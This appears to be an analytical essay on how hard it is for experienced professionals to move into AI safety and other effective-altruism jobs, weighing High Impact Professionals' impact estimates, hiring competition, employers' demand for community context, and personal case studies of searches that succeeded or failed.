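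In 2025, High Impact Professionals (HIP) estimated that donation pledges made up about 10% of its impact. If that held for the whole year, the remaining $2.25 million of the total is no more than about $45,000 per career transition. About 70 people made new pledges in 2025, 18 of them to give 10% of their income, and HIP values these pledges using Giving What We Can's assumptions. It expects the pledges alone to bring effective charities more money than HIP costs to run, so its value to donors does not depend entirely on the career figures.

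Dividing $2.5 million by the multiplier of 16.2 gives a cost of about $154,000. That is within the $136,000 to $232,000 range of annual budgets HIP proposed to donors in late 2024, so the multiplier seems to include HIP's spending but not the time of the volunteers who run almost all the groups. Including their time would lower the multiplier.

Multipliers from different organisations are not comparable either. *GWWC's 2025 Impact Evaluation Executive Summary* reports a multiplier of 7, based on the money Giving What We Can caused people to give to highly effective charities. Coefficient Giving estimates that its 2026 career grants will return about 5,500 times their cost, but this counts the social benefit of the work and not just money. It describes these estimates as early and uncertain. Its higher multiplier doesn't show that its grantees are hundreds of times more effective than HIP.

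### Would they have moved anyway?

IAP participants differ from typical professionals because they chose to apply, were willing to spend more than twenty hours on the course, and in most cases had already thought about how to do more good. Some would have changed jobs without any help. HIP also selects among the applicants, and it now considers this selection the step that most limits how many people it can help. If HIP gets better at picking people who are ready to move, its success rate will rise even if the course has no effect.

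Participants' own accounts are helpful but can't settle how much of a job change is due to the advice. One who took the course in 2024 wrote that it was among the best things they had done in their career and had helped them move to more meaningful work. People can usually tell whether a course gave them a useful idea or contact, but it is much harder for them to know whether they would have found another one a few months later. Some participants never report back, so HIP's counts may also miss real job changes.

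Several organisations can also claim credit for the same person's job change. Career Advising Meta Forum's *EA Career Advising Ecosystem Mapping* says that groups in and around effective altruism together provide thousands of advising sessions a year. Someone might read 80,000 Hours, take a BlueDot course, talk to a Successif adviser and join the IAP before getting a job. If all four count the move in full, their combined total will include it four times. HIP's programme adjustment should correct for this, but only if HIP knows what other help the person had and judges its importance fairly.

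The effect of the advice also depends on who would have got the job otherwise. Tony Gao suggested in a comment on HIP's fundraising page that more people already wanted high-impact jobs than there were jobs, so HIP might be adding to a surplus. Friedrich replied that organisations still had trouble finding exceptional experienced candidates, and that the best applicant was often much stronger than the next. She added that HIP also encourages people to found organisations, advise others or join boards, so not all of them compete for existing vacancies.

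Friedrich's reply is plausible for senior posts, where many AI safety organisations report shortages. It is less convincing for a job with several good finalists, where an extra applicant may only change who is hired. A participant who gets the job still benefits, but the organisation gains little. A success rate therefore matters more to someone considering the course than to a donor deciding whether to fund it.

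The most reliable test would be a randomised trial. HIP could identify more suitable applicants than it has places for, allocate the places by lottery, and a year later compare the people who got places with those who didn't. If 20% of people would change jobs within a year without the course and 30% would with it, HIP would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The total is about the number of people who took the course in its first nine rounds. HIP hopes to support hundreds of transitions a year within two years, and a trial would be practical at that size.

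An easier option would be to follow up applicants whom HIP narrowly rejected. They would differ somewhat from those it accepted, but if nearly as many of them had changed jobs after a year, the course would be unlikely to have caused most of the changes among participants. HIP could also record, before each round, how likely each participant seems to change jobs without help, so that its later adjustments would depend less on hindsight.

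Trials of job-search coaching for unemployed people are the nearest substitute, but their results would be hard to apply here. Unemployed people usually need a suitable job soon, and a trial can count any job as a success. Most people considering the IAP or Successif can keep their current job while they look for a particular kind of work, often at organisations with very few vacancies. Coaching that gets unemployed people back to work could still do little for people in this position.

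## Why are experienced applicants rejected, and what improves their chances?

Competition explains many rejections. Successif reports that hundreds of people, and sometimes more than a thousand, apply for a single job in AI risk. Numbers vary between employers. In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, Ball (2025) wrote that most of the roughly 25 jobs she had applied for at organisations connected with EA attracted 300 to 400 applicants, and that one, at Open Philanthropy, attracted over 1,200. Bella, who works at 80,000 Hours, replied that the five hiring rounds she had run there drew between 91 and 137 people each.

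Another commenter thought that more than 800 of the 1,200 applicants had sent automated or careless applications with no chance of success. That could still leave nearly 400 people competing for one job.

In 2023, a mid-career professional who had applied for 17 jobs at EA organisations surveyed 91 people looking for high-impact work about their experiences as applicants. She interviewed 19 of them for about 15 minutes each and published the results in 2024. She found respondents through EA Slack groups, Successif's Discord server and 80,000 Hours' LinkedIn group. About 30% of respondents were mid-career or senior.

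Of the 84 people who described their feelings about the search, 75 mentioned negative ones such as stress or hopelessness. The obstacles they listed most often were having to change fields (19 mentions), low confidence and similar personal difficulties (15), and competition (13). Eleven mentioned age, with about as many feeling too young as too old. Most interviewees complained that they couldn't tell how employers really made decisions. Many had received little useful feedback, even after long work tests.

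The survey can't show how often searches fail, because people who had found a job or given up had little reason to answer it. It also covered all the causes EA supports, not just AI safety.

### Are there already too many candidates?

The objection that career advice only adds to a surplus of candidates looks stronger when there are so many applicants. High Impact Professionals also encourages people to found organisations, but founders then have to compete for grants.

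The evidence is mixed on its other reply, that exceptional senior candidates are still rare. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, a grantmaker recalls being the only candidate left when the offer came, and doubts that the funder will find enough good people for its next three or four posts. But one AI safety employer said in 2026 that each hiring round usually produced at least 20 candidates who clearly deserved to advance.

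A lot depends on how much better the best candidate is than the next. A commenter on Ball's post cited a 2024 survey for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of EA organisation leaders. The median respondent valued hiring their first choice instead of their second at $225,000 for senior staff and $50,000 for junior staff. Ball gave these figures little weight, partly because she understood that only seven people had answered.

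Another commenter, Jason, doubted that employers could identify the best person so precisely. Even the SAT, a well-tested American university entrance exam, has too much random error to pick out the single best student in a large group, and hiring tests are probably less reliable. If an employer might choose someone else on a second try, many rejected finalists are about as good as the person who got the job.

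### Skilled, but new to the field

Competition only partly explains why experienced people often fail in the first round, even for jobs below their previous level. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, from April 2025, a writer who had talked to dozens of them at EA conferences suggests that many have the right skills but lack context. One skilled professional couldn't understand why Open Philanthropy had rejected them at the first stage for a chief of staff job, but told the writer that they understood after attending an EA conference shortly afterwards.

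One writer's definition of context includes knowing the field's organisations, arguments and people, understanding the history of effective altruism (EA), and having volunteered. Employers want to know whether a candidate is worried about catastrophic risks and how often they would have to argue with the candidate about strategy.

The writer expects context to matter more in:

- building up the field, for example by recruiting and training people
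- broad policy and strategy research
- theoretical technical research
- raising money from funders within the AI safety community
- middle and upper management, including leading an organisation

It should matter less in:

- experimental technical research, such as studying the inner workings of AI models
- specialist areas such as information security and the governance of computing power
- marketing and communications
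- operations

This disadvantages many mid-career professionals, whose main strength is often management. The writer expects employers filling senior posts to prefer a less experienced person who knows the field, partly because employers think older people are harder to persuade. Employers who rely on that generalisation will miss some open-minded candidates.

The list is one person's judgment, and some jobs already described don't fit it. Research managers at MATS need little context, while operations staff who run programmes often need a lot.

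In a comment on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a mid-career employee of a traditional grantmaker says Coefficient Giving turned them down for an "obvious lack of field signal". The applicant was already doing similar work elsewhere, though this explanation for the rejection is their own.

### Do employers ask for too much context?

Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why organisations that describe their work as urgent don't hire more of the strong candidates who apply. Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, answered that many applicants had excellent credentials but lacked the context or exact skills for the job, and that organisations often had too few managers to take on more staff. Nick objected that technology companies hired quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic and trained people who weren't perfect fits. He argued that if management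 is the real shortage, funders should pay for more managers and better training.

Drawing on conversations with mid-career people in High Impact Professionals' network, Alex Parry thought many employers overvalued experience within EA and might choose someone with two years of it over an outsider who had held much more responsibility. Another commenter worried that hiring insiders would encourage groupthink.

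In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek wrote that there were almost no groups of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. A commenter found this astounding because many people do this work in environmental, labour and health movements. Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard for employers to find.

Applicants do need some knowledge of AI safety to do the work. Someone who decides which research to fund, for example, needs to understand the risks it is meant to reduce. But knowing the field's vocabulary or having attended its events mostly shows that a person has spent time in the community. An employer could give a good outsider a reading list and a few weeks to catch up, which would be quicker than teaching a recent graduate to run a department.

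### Jobs that employers never advertise

Employers may fill 30–50% of paid roles in the movement without a traditional open hiring round, according to a guess in the April 2025 essay. Some ask their contacts to recommend a few candidates. Others hire a volunteer or contractor whose work they already know, and some people raise money for their own projects. Open rounds take a lot of staff time, and managers may think they already know most of the suitable people.

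Successif says that employers never publicly advertise about half of the jobs created in the United States, though this figure is only a guess. It concludes that people who only answer advertisements cut their chances by about half. That doesn't follow, because someone with no contacts has little chance of getting the unadvertised jobs either.

Ball wanted employers to make more use of their networks and High Impact Professionals' Talent Directory, to save everyone time. Peter, a hiring manager, replied that hiring through networks also reflects a preference for "people like us", while anyone can apply to an open hiring round. Open rounds are slow and crowded, but they may be the only way for an experienced outsider to get hired.

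### What 18 experienced professionals described

The 2026 interviews covered 18 experienced professionals who had tried to join the field and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. One organisation reported 670 applications for a single post. Most of the 18 professionals came to the study through publicity around the researchers' first article. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years' experience, called the move the most complicated career change they had made.

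One senior professional applying to manage a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews and a work trial. Another completed weeks of applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know their earlier work. Eight people described interviewers who were still learning how to assess candidates for the job, some of whom relied heavily on questions written by AI. Seven people wanted better feedback, because without it they couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill, had explained themselves badly or had just been unlucky.

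A good CV from another field is weaker evidence of ability than applicants may think. Employers found that some applicants couldn't talk about the experience listed on their CVs. At one organisation, people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did well by setting priorities and thinking independently.

Three organisations also said outside credentials were hard to interpret. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that really tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. This evidence from the employers' side supports Parry's complaint.

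Several professionals thought employers were too cautious, and some had heard that an organisation would rather leave a role empty than risk a bad hire. Lauren, who helps people find jobs in animal advocacy, defended this caution in the discussion of Ball's post, estimating that hiring the wrong person costs three to five times as much as a hiring round. But leaving a role empty also means work goes undone, which is especially serious for an organisation that thinks it has only a few years to prevent a catastrophe.

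The study probably attracted people who were unhappy with their search, and it included few employers. It also didn't separate people who had found jobs from those still looking. So we can't tell from the numbers how common each problem is, though the detailed accounts show that some hiring processes are badly run.

### Two searches

Chapman's *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* describes his successful job search as a 57-year-old urban planning consultant with 30 years of leadership experience. By the end of 2024, he had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, applications and related work, talked to about 140 people and applied for 21 jobs without success. In the first four months of 2025, he applied for 27 more and did seven work tests, which took 27 hours and paid $1,510 in total. That June, he became operations director at MATS.

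Chapman used both Successif and High Impact Professionals. His Successif adviser persuaded him to attend his first EA conference, where he learned about a programme for people starting AI safety organisations. He met researchers at Cadenza Labs through the programme and spent six months as their part-time, unpaid chief operating officer. Three of his four references came from activities he had taken up during his search.

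He believes that before he started, he already had the skills he later offered MATS. He gained knowledge of the field and contacts in it who could vouch for him, as expected from the context argument. He also had family support, flexible work and no deadline.

In *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, a former software developer describes their failed job search. After about five years as a developer, they began a master's degree in Canada to work on AI policy. They wrote a thesis on how governments could prepare for AI crises, regularly sent a senior official summaries of safety research, and completed a government internship. They then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and for openings at organisations connected with the International AI Safety Report. A year after the internship, they had received no interviews and had decided to stop.

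The developer blames a shortage of jobs in Canada and their own lack of direct experience in AI governance. They had hoped to help researchers and policymakers understand each other, but before the interview stage they had no good way to convince employers that this was needed. People the developer met had repeatedly said they sounded extremely well qualified.

This person knew far more about AI safety than most newcomers, so learning about the field is not enough to get hired. Their experience also suggests that praise from people with no job to offer is poor evidence of someone's chances, and that invitations to interview are better evidence.

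### Which remedies help?

Successif recommends building relationships. It says one successful advisee talked to about 100 people before finding a suitable job, while others needed only a few conversations. Successif doesn't report how many conversations its unsuccessful advisees had, so we can't tell from these examples how much networking helps. But a referral could plausibly make a large difference in a crowded hiring round.

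A rough calculation shows why. Vasco, a commenter on Ball's post, suggested comparing the expected benefit of an application with the cost of the time it takes. The first stage is worth completing if

$$p \times V > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of an offer, $V$ is what the offer would be worth to the applicant and $c$ is the cost of their time. Suppose an offer is worth $20,000 and 400 equally good people apply. The expected benefit is $50, while three hours' work at $30 an hour costs $90. If a referral raises the chance of an offer to 2%, the expected benefit becomes $400. Later stages take more time, but by then the candidate's odds have improved.

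Small projects can help employers who don't know how to judge experience from outside AI safety. Successif suggests freelancing, writing articles or working on an open research question. But it is hard to know which projects will impress employers. One product specialist in the 2026 interviews had been told to build something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Asking an organisation what it needs and doing a small piece of that is safer. Chapman's funding proposals for Cadenza Labs gave his colleagues direct evidence of how he worked.

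Karen Maria Alston, who has more than 20 years' experience in communications and related work, doubts that everyone should write publicly. She argues that public writing makes sense for research, policy or communications, but that in operations the work itself is usually better evidence.

Volunteering can lead to a job or a useful introduction, as the school principal's did, but it can also go on too long. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes treating her paid web design work like a side project for six months. She redesigned websites for two AI safety organisations without pay, and by June had promising leads but no paid contract. She had also heard of people feeling exploited. Volunteers can protect themselves by agreeing on a small task, an end date and a reference before they start.

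Further study is most useful when it fills a gap that an employer has identified. The former developer's degree took much longer than a short course and still didn't give them the experience employers wanted. The April 2025 essay suggests that people can also learn about the field by working with younger people who know it well but lack the experience to raise money for ambitious projects. Chapman's work with Cadenza Labs was similar.

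The best way to improve an applicant's chances depends on the stage at which they are usually rejected. Someone who regularly reaches the final stages may just need to apply more times, while someone who never gets an interview should probably try a different type of job, or find a person who can recommend them, before sending many more applications.

### The cost of trying

Almost all of these remedies take time, and many bring in no money. Alston says one of her career mentors is leaving the field because of family obligations and the need to earn. She asks whether AI safety is selecting people who can withstand a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. Seven of the professionals in the 2026 interviews no longer felt able to keep investing in the move.

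Parents and carers have less time for a job search. One parent of small children, replying to Nick, wrote that they had a demanding job and few resources left for a search. The parent saw no point in applying if organisations could fill their posts with recent graduates of elite universities.

Policy jobs often require living in Washington or Brussels, which rules out people who can't move. Some employers also hold in-person work tests that last several days, so applicants may need visas, travel money and time off before they know whether they have a job. In the 2023 survey, 11 responses mentioned immigration problems or perceived discrimination based on where people came from.

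Moving into AI safety doesn't always mean a pay cut, and Coefficient Giving has a reputation for paying well. But someone who gives up a senior post for a more junior job could lose status and income without gaining much of an advantage, because many young applicants already know the field.

Moving into AI safety is hardest for people with dependants, little savings or no right to work where the jobs are. Three of the professionals in the 2026 interviews received grants or paid fellowships, but one who had successfully changed careers said the grants were hard for outsiders to understand. In *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, someone who spent about seven months focused on applications recommends starting useful projects instead, but only to people with enough of a financial safety net.

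Keeping a job during the search limits the damage if the search fails. *Not knowing how this ends* is by a woman who left a 20-year aviation career in September 2025 with nothing else arranged, because she was too exhausted to plan while working. She has since applied for jobs and programmes in several causes, including AI safety, and is still looking. She suspects she needs experience and contacts to get into the programmes that would provide them.
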